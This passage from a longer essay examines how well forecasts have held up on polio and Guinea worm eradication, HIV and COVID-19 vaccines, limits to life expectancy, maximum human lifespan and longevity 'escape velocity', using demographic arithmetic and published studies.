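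Wild polio cases have not fallen steadily. *Polio Global update* (2026), a table of figures reported to WHO, gives annual totals from 2018 to 2025 of 33, 176, 140, 6, 30, 12, 99 and 52. A forecaster who saw the 6 cases of 2021 could easily have expected zero within a year or two. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, up from 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where the wild virus is still endemic. Pakistan had 11 cases by the start of December, down from 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). The two countries planned a joint campaign for mid-December, with Pakistan alone aiming to reach more than 45 million children. Most of the remaining work is vaccinating children in places that are hard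 to reach or unsafe, and nobody has a good way to predict when a conflict will end.

The campaign against Guinea worm has nearly eliminated human cases without a vaccine or any medicine. People catch the parasite by drinking water that contains infected water fleas. About a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, and if the patient cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases larvae into the water. Health workers filter or treat the water, keep patients away from it and pay rewards for reports of new cases. The Carter Center, which leads the campaign, reports in *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) that there were about 3.5 million human cases in 1986, 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

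Dogs have made Guinea worm much harder to eradicate. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, reports that infections in dogs have complicated the campaign since 2012 and that WHO changed its definition of eradication in 2023. Eradication now requires at least three years without an adult female worm emerging in people or animals anywhere in the world. The Carter Center's country figures for 2025 add up to 683 infected animals, up from 664 the year before. Counting only human cases would therefore make the campaign look closer to its goal than it is.

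The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) lists only one human case in 2026 by 29 May, an Ethiopian man who had drunk from forest ponds that baboons also used. But 2025 also had only one case by the end of May, and nine more followed between June and September. More encouragingly, animal infections in Cameroon, the worst-affected country in 2025, fell from 250 in the first four months of that year to 88 in the same months of 2026. Even so, genetic studies indicate that every affected country is failing to detect some infections.

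The Associated Press (2026) reports that the animal infections make it harder to predict when eradication might come. The earliest possible date is 2029, because worms were still emerging in 2026 and eradication requires three years without any. To meet WHO's current target of 2030, the last worm would have to emerge by about the end of 2027, which looks unlikely with hundreds of infected animals in several countries.

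### The two-year forecast for an HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that American scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus later named HIV. She expected a blood test to be widely available in about six months, and hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years". American regulators licensed the blood test in March 1985, about five months later than she had expected.

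The vaccine forecast was also nearly right as worded. French and Zairean researchers began small human tests in 1986, and the first American trial began in 1987. Heckler had not said when a vaccine would work, though many people thought she had. Even the measles vaccine, a favourable precedent, had taken nine years to arrive after researchers first isolated the virus. In 1997 President Bill Clinton compared developing an AIDS vaccine to landing on the Moon and set a clearer goal of having an effective one within ten years, but there is still no such vaccine.

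Eight large trials have tested whether a vaccine prevents infection:

| Year of result | Trial and place | Volunteers | Effect on infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | AIDSVAX, mainly North America | About 5,400 | None |
| 2003 | AIDSVAX, Thailand | About 2,500 | None |
| 2007 | STEP, mainly the Americas | About 3,000 | None, and possible harm in some men |
| 2009 | RV144, Thailand | About 16,400 | 31% fewer |
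| 2013 | HVTN 505, United States | About 2,500 | None |
| 2020 | HVTN 702, South Africa | About 5,400 | None |
| 2021 | Imbokodo, southern Africa | About 2,600 | 25% fewer, which could be chance |
| 2023 | Mosaico, Europe and the Americas | About 3,900 | None |

The only encouraging result came from RV144, an HIV vaccine trial in which 51 people who received the vaccines became infected, compared with 74 who received a placebo. That evidence was weak, because a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 25 even if the vaccines had no effect. In HVTN 702, a later trial of a version adapted to the strain common in South Africa, about as many people became infected in the vaccine group as in the placebo group.

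Most vaccines imitate an infection that people can recover from. Smallpox survivors were immune for life, so doctors knew the immune system could defeat the virus and only had to trigger the same response safely. But almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The virus attacks the cells that coordinate the immune response, and within days it inserts its genes into the DNA of some long-lived cells, where it can lie dormant. A vaccine that only made the illness milder would leave the patient infected for life, so an HIV vaccine has to stop nearly every infection at the start.

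HIV also changes extremely fast. An untreated patient produces around ten billion virus particles a day, and roughly one copy in three contains a new error. Sugars cover most of the virus's outer protein and hide the few parts that stay the same. Some patients eventually make antibodies that block many strains, but usually only after years of infection, when their own virus has already mutated to escape them. Researchers are now trying to guide the immune system towards making such antibodies with a series of different vaccines. In an early trial published in 2022, the first vaccine in one such series activated the kind of immune cell that can develop into a producer of these antibodies in 35 of 36 recipients. The trial demonstrated only this one step, and nobody knows how many more the full series will need.

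### Drugs did much of what people wanted from a vaccine

The first HIV drug, AZT, reached patients in 1987, but the virus usually became resistant to it. In the mid-1990s doctors began combining three drugs, which makes resistance much less likely. Combining drugs does the same in some cancers. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. People who start treatment early now have a near-normal life expectancy, and those whose treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels do not pass it on through sex.

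Researchers later found that the drugs could also protect people who did not have HIV. Lenacapavir, which interferes with the virus's protein shell, stays in the body for six months after an injection under the skin. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it became infected. Sixteen of the 1,068 women who received an established daily pill became infected, partly because many did not take it regularly. American regulators approved the injections for prevention in June 2025.

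For the person receiving it, this is close to what a vaccine was meant to provide, except that the protection ends if the injections stop. Heckler's audience in 1984 had little reason to expect a drug to do this, because doctors then had very few effective drugs against any virus. A forecast of "a way to protect most people from HIV" could have come true in several ways, but a forecast of a vaccine could come true only through a vaccine. There were about 1.3 million new infections in 2024, and the next question is who will pay for the injections. The American list price is over $28,000 a year, but manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year in poorer countries from 2027.

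### COVID-19 vaccines arrived early

In February 2020 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that a first COVID-19 vaccine could be ready in 18 months. In early March Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease scientist, estimated a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, who had helped to invent a rotavirus vaccine, called Fauci's estimate "ridiculously optimistic". The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

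Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months later, on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed on 11 December. Both dates were earlier than Fauci's range. The forecast was right if it meant full American approval, which came in August 2021.

Experts were still too cautious about COVID-19 vaccines in the summer of 2020. That June, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists when the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a vaccine. The median best guess was about September 2021, and the median soonest date was June 2021. All American adults became eligible in April 2021.

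The usual base rate misled the specialists because much of the work had been done before 2020. Research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the spike protein as the best target. By 2017 American scientists had worked out how to hold the MERS spike in the shape it has before entering a cell, by changing two of its building blocks, and the same change worked on the new virus. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that it caused less inflammation. Other researchers had developed fatty particles to deliver RNA into cells, and regulators had approved a drug that used them in 2018. Moderna could therefore inject its first volunteer just over two months after the sequence appeared.

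HIV research also helped the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The network that ran many of the American COVID-19 trials drew on clinics and staff from the HIV trials, and Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine used the same carrier virus as the HIV vaccines tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials.

Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run in sequence. The epidemic shortened the wait for results because enough volunteers caught the disease quickly. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers and needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 for its main analysis, 162 of them in the placebo group. About fifty vaccines were in human trials by the end of 2020, so the world did not depend on any one of them. Merck, one of the most experienced manufacturers, abandoned both of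 its candidates in January 2021.

Most people recover from COVID-19, so there was good reason to think a vaccine could work. Eradication is far less plausible, because people can spread the virus before they feel ill, immunity to infection fades within months, and the virus also circulates in wild deer.

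## Rising life expectancy and the limits forecast for it

As fewer children died of infections, American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 68 in 1950. In the longest-lived countries, most of the gains since then have come from lower death rates after the age of 65. Demographers have argued for decades about how much further life expectancy can rise. Some expect it to approach 100 this century, while others expect it to stall at around 85 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing.

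### How to measure length of life

Life expectancy is an average, while maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches. Jeanne Calment, a French woman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record. Life expectancy can rise a long way without anyone outliving her, because it rises when fewer people die young. Between 1990 and 2019, life expectancy rose in several long-lived countries while maximum lifespan stayed the same, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

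Governments publish *period* life expectancy each year. This is how long a baby would live, on average, if one year's death rates at every age never changed. *Cohort* life expectancy is the average age at death of the people born in a particular year, so nobody knows it for certain until almost all of them have died.

A single bad year can distort period life expectancy. In 1918 influenza cut the American figure by about 12 years, but the figure recovered the next year. Cohort life expectancy is steadier. It is also usually higher, because death rates at each age tend to fall during people's lives. In high-income countries, it was 62 for people born in 1900 and 80 for those born in 1938, according to *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*, from the La Follette School of Public Affairs.

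### The record since 1840

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country each year. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000, at almost 85. Between those years, the record rose by just under three months (0.243 years) per year, so steadily that a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation.

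Meanwhile, experts repeatedly published limits to life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach "in the light of present knowledge", and from these rates calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Women of European descent in New Zealand had already passed Dublin's limit in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93, but he had no figures for that country. Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy exceeded the limits published between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication. Like Pickering with aeroplanes, Dublin calculated correctly but assumed that people would have only the means already available to them.

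Oeppen and Vaupel proposed extending the line instead, which would take the record to 100 by about 2060. The record has since fallen well behind that line. Japanese women still have the highest life expectancy of any country, at 87.33 years in 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. The record would have been nearly 91 if the old pace had continued from 2000. The pandemic explains little of the shortfall, because the Japanese figure was already almost two years behind in 2019. At the pace since 2000, the record would not reach 100 until about 2140.

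Official forecasters had made the opposite mistake of predicting too small a rise. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast that life expectancy for both sexes combined would be 82.95 years in 2050. Oeppen and Vaupel preferred a projection from the fall in death rates since 1950, which gave 90.91 years, with a 90% range of 87.64 to 94.18. The 2025 figures for women and men average 84.3, so Japan has already passed the official forecast for 2050. But if life expectancy keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it will reach only about 87.5 by 2050, just below Oeppen and Vaupel's range.

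Demographers still disagree about whether the linear rise in life expectancy has slowed. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from the French demographic institute INED, argues that the pace has always varied and was slower when medicine was reducing deaths from heart disease than when it was defeating infections. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher maintained in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (2021) that the rise of almost 2.5 years a decade had continued to the present. A line fitted to 180 years of data hardly changes when the last twenty years fall a little below it, so a good overall fit is weak evidence about the current pace.

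### Olshansky's limit near 85

In the late 1980s, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky began asking how low death rates would have to go to produce a given life expectancy, rather than how low they would go. He recounts this in *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a webinar transcript from the American Federation for Aging Research. In 1990, he and two colleagues concluded from American data that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85 (88 for women and 82 for men) unless someone learned to control ageing. Reaching 100 would have required death rates to fall by about 90% at every age.

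In *The Great Debate on the Outlook for Human Longevity*, the demographer Jacob Siegel (2005) repeated the calculation with American death rates for 2000, when life expectancy was 77. Cutting death rates by 45% at every age would raise life expectancy to 85, and cutting them by 82% would raise it to 100. The age-adjusted death rate had fallen by 29% in the previous thirty years. At that pace, an 82% cut would take about 150 years.

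Some versions of the 1990 limit have held better than others. Olshansky and his colleagues also wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years, and Japanese women passed that in 1996. This test is slightly unfair, since the figure was probably meant for both sexes together. Male life expectancy reached 82.52 in Sweden in 2025 and 82.4 in Switzerland, according to La Télé's *Longévité au Japon* (2026), and both figures are slightly above the male limit. Japanese women remain eight months short of the female limit of 88. No country's combined figure is clearly above 85, so that limit has held up far better than Dublin's.

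In 2024 Olshansky and three co-authors published a new test in *Nature Aging*, using data for 1990 to 2019 from the world's longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 and that a radical increase this century was unlikely, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024). They estimated that at most about 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 unless ageing itself slowed.

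### Why each extra year gets harder

In the same webinar, the economist Andrew Scott compares life expectancy to a telescope whose segments are the chances of surviving from birth to 20, from 20 to 40, and so on. In rich countries the early segments are already almost fully extended. According to Siegel, the American age-adjusted death rate fell by 30% between 1900 and 1930, and life expectancy rose by 26%. Between 1970 and 2000 the death rate fell by almost as much, 29%, but life expectancy rose by only 9%, because fewer early deaths were left to prevent. Saving a baby can add seventy years to a life, compared with perhaps six for an 85-year-old.

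The formula for life-table entropy makes this exact. Vaupel and Yashin (1987) derive it in *Targeting lifesaving* and credit it to the demographer Nathan Keyfitz. If *l*(*x*) is the share of babies who survive to age *x*, life expectancy is the total of *l*(*x*) over all ages.

1. If death rates fall by a fraction *δ* at every age, the share surviving to age *x* rises from *l*(*x*) to *l*(*x*)^(1 − *δ*).
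2. When *δ* is small, this adds about −*δ* *l*(*x*) ln *l*(*x*) at each age.
3. Adding this up over all ages and dividing by life expectancy gives the proportional gain, which is *δ* × *H*.

Here *H* is:

−∫ *l*(*x*) ln *l*(*x*) d*x* ÷ ∫ *l*(*x*) d*x*

The proportional gain in life expectancy is about *H* times the proportional cut in death rates. If the risk of death were the same at every age, *H* would be 1, and a 10% cut would lengthen life by about 10%. If everyone died at exactly the same age, *H* would be 0, and a small cut would not lengthen life. In real populations, *H* has fallen as deaths have become concentrated in old age.

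Siegel's calculations imply that *H* was a little under 0.2 in the United States in 2000. If *H* was 0.18, a 10% cut in death rates at every age would have raised life expectancy by 1.8%, or about 1.4 years. Multiplying *H* by the cut in death rates is accurate only for small changes. For a 50% cut, it gives a gain of 9%, while the full calculation gives 12%.

### What curing cancer would add

Keyfitz applied this reasoning to a single disease. If doctors could suddenly cure all cancer, deaths would at first drop by the number of people who now die of it. But deaths from other causes would soon rise, and the lasting effect would be fairly small, as Keyfitz (1977) argues in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*

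Cancer causes about one death in five in the United States today, typically when people are in their early seventies. If cancer were eliminated, someone saved at that age might live another 15 years before dying of heart disease, a stroke or dementia. Life expectancy would therefore rise by about a fifth of 15 years, or three years.

The entropy rule gives a similar answer. *H* can be divided among the causes of death, so if cancer contributes a fifth of an *H* of 0.18, eliminating it would raise a life expectancy of 77 years by about 3.6%, or 2.8 years. A letter by the population biologist Joel Cohen (1984) cites Keyfitz's estimate of 2.3 years for American men at 1964 death rates.

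This is an average of no gain for four in five people, who would die of something else at the same age as before, and 15 more years for the other one in five. A cure can therefore be important even if it has only a small effect on life expectancy.

The calculation also assumes that people saved from cancer would have an ordinary risk of dying from everything else. Many would have a higher risk. A smoker cured of lung cancer still has damaged arteries, for example, so the true gain might be smaller. But cancer also weakens some people who then die of another cause, and a cure would save them too. Siegel thinks the first effect is probably larger.

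It is therefore risky to infer longer lives from medical progress. A forecaster could correctly predict a cure for cancer and still be wrong to expect life expectancy to reach 90.

### The cohort forecasts of 2025

The dispute so far has mostly been about period figures. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) instead asked how long people now alive will live. They used death records from 23 high-income countries. The last cohort they could follow to age 85 was born in 1938, so they forecast the remaining death rates for women born between 1939 and 2000, using six methods that included the United Nations' projections.

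Life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year between the 1900 and 1938 cohorts. If that pace had continued, women born in 1980 would have been the first to live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave a slower rise, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no cohort born up to 2000 reached an average of 100 under any of them.

Forecasting methods of this sort have often been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose records were complete. The methods' average errors ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 years. Errors of that size could account for 79% of the gap between the forecasts and the old trend for the worst method but only 13% for the best, so the evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for its size.

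The slowdown comes mainly from children under five, whose death rates are now so low that further cuts add almost nothing to life expectancy. In Switzerland, this age group accounts for more than half of the slowdown. These deaths have already been recorded, so no future treatment can change them. Even when the researchers doubled the forecast improvement in death rates at every age, Swiss life expectancy rose by an average of only 0.32 years per cohort.

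Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, cite this work as support for Olshansky's conclusion. It does support the claim that gains are slowing, but it implies life expectancies much higher than his limit. Added to a life expectancy of about 80 for the 1938 cohort, the forecast gains would give women born in 2000 in the leading country an average life of roughly 93 to 98 years. They could reach that average only if death rates late this century were well below those that produce a period life expectancy of 85. Andrade and colleagues say that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

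### Regions where people already live longest

In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, a published reply to the 2024 study, Jdanov and Jasilionis accept that further gains will be difficult but argue that forecasters should also look at the longest-lived groups within countries. A national average can stall because poorer areas fall behind, even if nobody is near a limit.

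Bonnet and colleagues tested this with 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. They compared the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy in each year with the tenth that had the lowest:

| Average gain per year, in days | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, leading regions | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, lagging regions | 129 | 106 | 59 |
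| Women, leading regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, lagging regions | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Most of the slowdown happened in the lagging regions. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that life expectancy has not yet reached its limit, because the leading regions kept gaining at a fairly stable pace.

That reading is fair for men, but the evidence for women is less encouraging. Women's annual gains in life expectancy in the leading regions fell by about a quarter between the 1990s and the 2010s, to half the 89 days a year on Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line. The regions that led in the 1990s also slowed down, and the set of leading regions changed from year to year. Western inner London, for example, climbed from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019, though some of that rise may have come from healthier, richer people moving in.

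The ages at which progress stalled give the optimists a better argument. Among women aged 55 to 74, the risk of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Between 75 and 84, the decline hardly slowed. If Europeans were approaching a biological limit, one would expect it to affect the oldest first. Deaths at 60 have more to do with smoking, drinking, diet and poverty, and the leading regions show that existing medicine could prevent many of these deaths.

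Bonnet and colleagues also note that in the 1960s many experts thought progress in life expectancy had ended, because infections no longer killed many people in rich countries. Then deaths from heart disease began to fall, and in the United States the death rate from the major cardiovascular diseases dropped by 31% between 1970 and 2000. They suggest that advances against cancer and dementia could have a similar effect. This history is a good reason to distrust forecast limits on life expectancy, but it doesn't show when the next such advance will come, and by Keyfitz's arithmetic that advance would have to reduce several diseases at once.

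### Which forecasts held

Siegel thought that those who extended the trend had no theory of why it should continue, and that those who argued from biology had no statistical model and set no dates. The record since then supports both criticisms.

Extending the trend has worked fairly well over 20 to 30 years. Oeppen and Vaupel's line was about three and a half years too high after 25 years, an error of 4%, and most of the methods Andrade and colleagues tested did better. Fixed ceilings have done worse, and the one that has held up longest made an explicit exception for slowing ageing. Women's record life expectancy in 2050 would be about 90 at the pace since 2000 and about 93 at the older pace. A reasonable forecast is 90, with a range of 88 to 93.

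Forecasts of decline need similar care. In 2005 Olshansky and colleagues warned that obesity would give American children shorter lives than their parents, and Olshansky now says this has happened. It is too early to tell, since nearly all of those children are still alive. American life expectancy stagnated in the 2010s, but Bonnet and colleagues attribute this mainly to drug deaths and a failure to reduce heart disease further. Obesity can explain only part of the stagnation.

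A 2009 report in *The Lancet* forecast that more than half of the babies then being born would live to 100. Its lead author, Kaare Christensen, told The Washington Times (2009) that life expectancy had risen in a straight line for over 150 years, with no sign of a ceiling. In the same article, Ray Kurzweil called the estimate of 100 absurdly low, and his co-author Terry Grossman predicted that by 2050 the only deaths would be accidental.

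For most people to live to 100, life expectancy would not have to rise quite as far as 100, because early deaths pull the average age at death below the median. In the American life table for 2000, the average was 77 and the median was 80. About half of the women born in the leading country in 2000 might therefore reach 100 under the most favourable of the 2025 cohort forecasts. Most would not under the other forecasts, and men would be less likely than women to reach 100 everywhere.

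No generation has yet come close to having half its members reach 100. Japan had 107,677 centenarians in September 2026, according to Japan Today's *Number of centenarians in Japan tops 100,000 for 1st time*. About 2.1 million babies were born there in 1926, so even if all the centenarians had been born that year, only 5% of that generation would have reached 100. For half the babies born in 2009 to do so, death rates among people in their eighties and nineties would have to fall much faster than they have since 2000.

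## Slowing or reversing ageing

On 15 September 2000 two American researchers on ageing, Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky, bet on whether anyone would reach the age of 150 by 2150. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and they signed a contract to pay the winner, or his descendants, in 2150. Austad wins if someone has reached 150 by then and is of sound mind (Fight Aging!, *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*, 2016). Austad had told a reporter that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky, who had forecast that life expectancy would stall near 85, assumed Austad had been misquoted and phoned to check, according to The Herald, but Austad stood by the claim.

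Austad expects drugs that slow ageing to make this possible. Olshansky thinks that fixed genetic programmes are an obstacle to living much longer, and McCann reports in *Wanna Bet?* that he put the upper limit at 130. The two men doubled the stakes to $600 in 2016, after a paper in *Nature* argued that human lifespan had already reached its limit. The Herald puts the eventual prize at about $200 million. That is also a bold forecast, because the fund would have to grow by a little over 9% a year for 150 years.

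### Is there a maximum lifespan?

Jeanne Calment holds the record for the longest human life, at 122 years and 164 days, and nobody else is known for certain to have reached 120. In 2019 the Russian mathematician Nikolay Zak argued that Calment had died in 1934 and that her daughter had taken over her identity. Most demographers reject this.

In the paper that led to the higher stakes, Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg looked at the age of the oldest person to die each year in four countries with good records. That age rose until about 1995, then levelled off at around 115. They treated Calment as an outlier. Critics objected that the researchers had chosen where to split the data after looking at it, and that the plateau depended on about a dozen deaths, one per year.

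For most of adult life, the yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If it kept doubling, survival beyond a certain age would be practically impossible. In 2018 Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues studied records of 3,836 Italians aged 105 or more and found that the risk stopped rising after 105, which would mean that human lifespan has no fixed maximum. Sceptics replied that a few wrong birth dates could produce the same pattern, because people who are younger than their recorded age die at a lower rate and so make up a growing share of the survivors.

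Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, turned the flat death rate into a forecast. They used 1,119 carefully checked records of people from 13 countries who had died at 110 or older, and found no sign that the risk kept rising after that age. On their estimate, the chance that someone aged 110 lives at least another *x* years is:

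e^(−0.733*x*)

That gives a 48% chance of surviving one more year. The chance of matching Calment is about 1 in 9,000, and the chance of reaching 130 is about 1 in 2.3 million. Pearce and Raftery combined these odds with projections of how many people will reach 110 this century. Their results imply that roughly 300,000 will.

| Age that someone reaches by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 124 | More than 99% |
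| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3% |
| 140 | About 0.01% |

Leaving out Calment's record made little difference. But the probabilities for the lower ages are probably too high, because they don't allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Very few people live past 113, so there is little evidence on whether the risk of death stays flat after that. Still, this is a proper prediction that requires no new medicine.

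Austad's side of the bet does require new medicine. By the same formula, the chance that a 110-year-old reaches 150 is about 1 in 5 trillion. If 300,000 people reached 110, Austad would have an even chance of winning only if their yearly chance of survival rose from 48% to about 72%, which means cutting their death rate by more than half. A drug that strong would also bring more people to 110, so the survival rate needed is somewhat lower.

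Other researchers have estimated a limit on lifespan from measurements of the body. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites a finding, based on blood markers of ageing, that the body could not sustain life beyond some age between 120 and 150, even in ideal conditions. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, mentions several results near 150. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast that AI will help people live that long. The researchers' estimates extrapolate far beyond the ages of the oldest people measured. They also describe untreated bodies, so they are weak evidence about what a drug could do.

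### The arithmetic of escape velocity

The boldest forecasts are about "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The biologist Aubrey de Grey, a self-taught specialist in ageing, made the case for it in his essay *Escape Velocity* (2004). The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair had said that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. De Grey sided with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, who had answered Sinclair that modest success tends to encourage people to go much further.

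The first treatments would not have to be very good, because if one gave a 60-year-old another twenty years, researchers would have that time to invent a better one. Steele gives a more ordinary example, in which a child of the 1950s avoids polio thanks to a new vaccine and a heart attack in middle age thanks to statins, and lives long enough to receive a cancer treatment of the 2020s.

Suppose someone has *R* years left on average, and medicine gives back *g* years for each year that passes. They lose 1 − *g* years annually, so they will live for another *R*/(1 − *g*) years. For a person with 40 years left:

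| Time regained each year | Further years of life |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 2 months | 48 |
| 4 months | 60 |
| 6 months | 80 |
| 11 months | 480 |
| 12 months | No limit |

Almost all of the benefit comes in the last few months. Ray Kurzweil believes people already regain about four months a year, according to 24 Канал's November 2026 Ukrainian news report, *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*. Steele estimates a couple of months. Women's record life expectancy has risen by only about 40 days a year since 2000.

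Death rates are a better measure of how far there is to go. If the risk of dying doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9% each year. For a person's risk to stay constant as they grow older, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year. The age-adjusted American death rate fell by about 1.1% a year between 1970 and 2000, so progress would have to be roughly seven times faster. Even then, an 80-year-old whose yearly risk stayed at 5% would have about a 50% chance of dying within 14 years.

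De Grey's argument depends on later treatments arriving faster than the remaining problems get harder. That could happen, but the people the first treatments save will later die of whatever those treatments did not repair. Keyfitz's calculation about cancer illustrates the same difficulty.

### The dates that de Grey and Kurzweil gave

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
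|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year | 2011 | Past, and wrong |
| De Grey, 2005 | Tripling the remaining life of two-year-old mice, given enough funding | About 2015 | Past, and not achieved |
| De Grey, 2005 | No treatments available to people for at least 20 years | 2025 | Past, and right |
| De Grey, 2006 | An end to the harmful effects of ageing | 2031 | Not yet due |
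| De Grey, 2021 | A 50% chance of escape velocity | 2036 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Escape velocity for people who are "diligent" | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | Escape velocity | About 2032 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrongly assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, about twice the true pace. His 2029 date comes from a talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), and "about 2032" comes from Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026). The Ukrainian report, from four months later, still gives 2029. The 2024 version is hard to score because of the word "diligent", since people who keep ageing might not have been diligent enough.

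De Grey's mouse forecast is only a partial failure, because it depended on funding that he thought never came. His one clear success was a cautious statement in *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, his reply to a magazine profile, that he did not expect the technologies to be available to people for at least 20 years. His 2006 forecast, reported by Live Science, therefore left only a few years between the first possible treatments and the end of ageing's harms. He has also claimed that some people now alive will live for 1,000 years, as The Week's *Mr. Immortality* reports, but nobody will be able to check that for centuries.

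### The Technology Review challenge

De Grey's programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), aims to repair the damage caused by the chemistry of life rather than prevent it. It lists seven kinds of damage that build up with age, including lost cells, mutations, cells that fail to die when they should, and waste inside and between cells, and proposes a repair for each. The plan is unusually explicit for so ambitious a goal, but if each kind of damage can be fatal on its own, all seven repairs have to work.

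In February 2005 *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a sceptical profile of de Grey. Its editor, Jason Pontin, then looked for a working specialist in the biology of ageing to refute de Grey's science, but had not found one by June, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. Either the specialists thought SENS too silly to spend time on, or, as de Grey preferred to believe, they rejected it without reading the details.

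To try to settle this, Pontin announced a $20,000 prize in July, half from the magazine and half from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded. To win, a molecular biologist who had published on ageing had to show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". That was hard to prove, because an idea can be mistaken, or very unlikely to work, and still deserve discussion.

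The specialists who criticised de Grey in Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?* thought he was seriously harming their field by promoting an agenda with no support in existing knowledge. Three teams eventually submitted qualifying entries. De Grey answered each entry, and the teams replied. The five judges, none of whom specialised in ageing, were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist and doctor Anita Goel, the doctor Vikram Kumar, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold and the geneticist Craig Venter.

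On 11 July 2006 the magazine announced that nobody had won. The judges thought that SENS had not persuaded many knowledgeable scientists, but that the challengers had not shown it to be plainly wrong. They considered it an idea that had yet to be tested. *SENS survives Pontin's challenge* (2006) quotes their reasoning that conventional wisdom is usually correct and most radical ideas are wrong, but that the exceptions are often the most important discoveries. Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* quotes Venter as writing that the best of the three teams, led by the geneticist Preston Estep, had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its supporters "have not made a compelling case for it".

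Both sides found something to like in the verdict. De Grey noted that the panel had rejected all three entries, and thought his colleagues had been unwise to be so outspoken. Pontin gave the magazine's $10,000 to Estep's team anyway, and they donated it to a charity that funds ageing research. *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep, 2006) argued that SENS had many features of pseudoscience, including false and misleading claims, but acknowledged that no clear line separates pseudoscience from science.

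The judges did not have to assess de Grey's 25-year forecast, so SENS surviving the challenge was not evidence for it. One part of SENS, removing worn-out cells that do not die, has since gained support in animals. In 2018 researchers gave mice about two years old two drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, that kill some of these cells. The treated mice lived 36% longer from then on than untreated mice.

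### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

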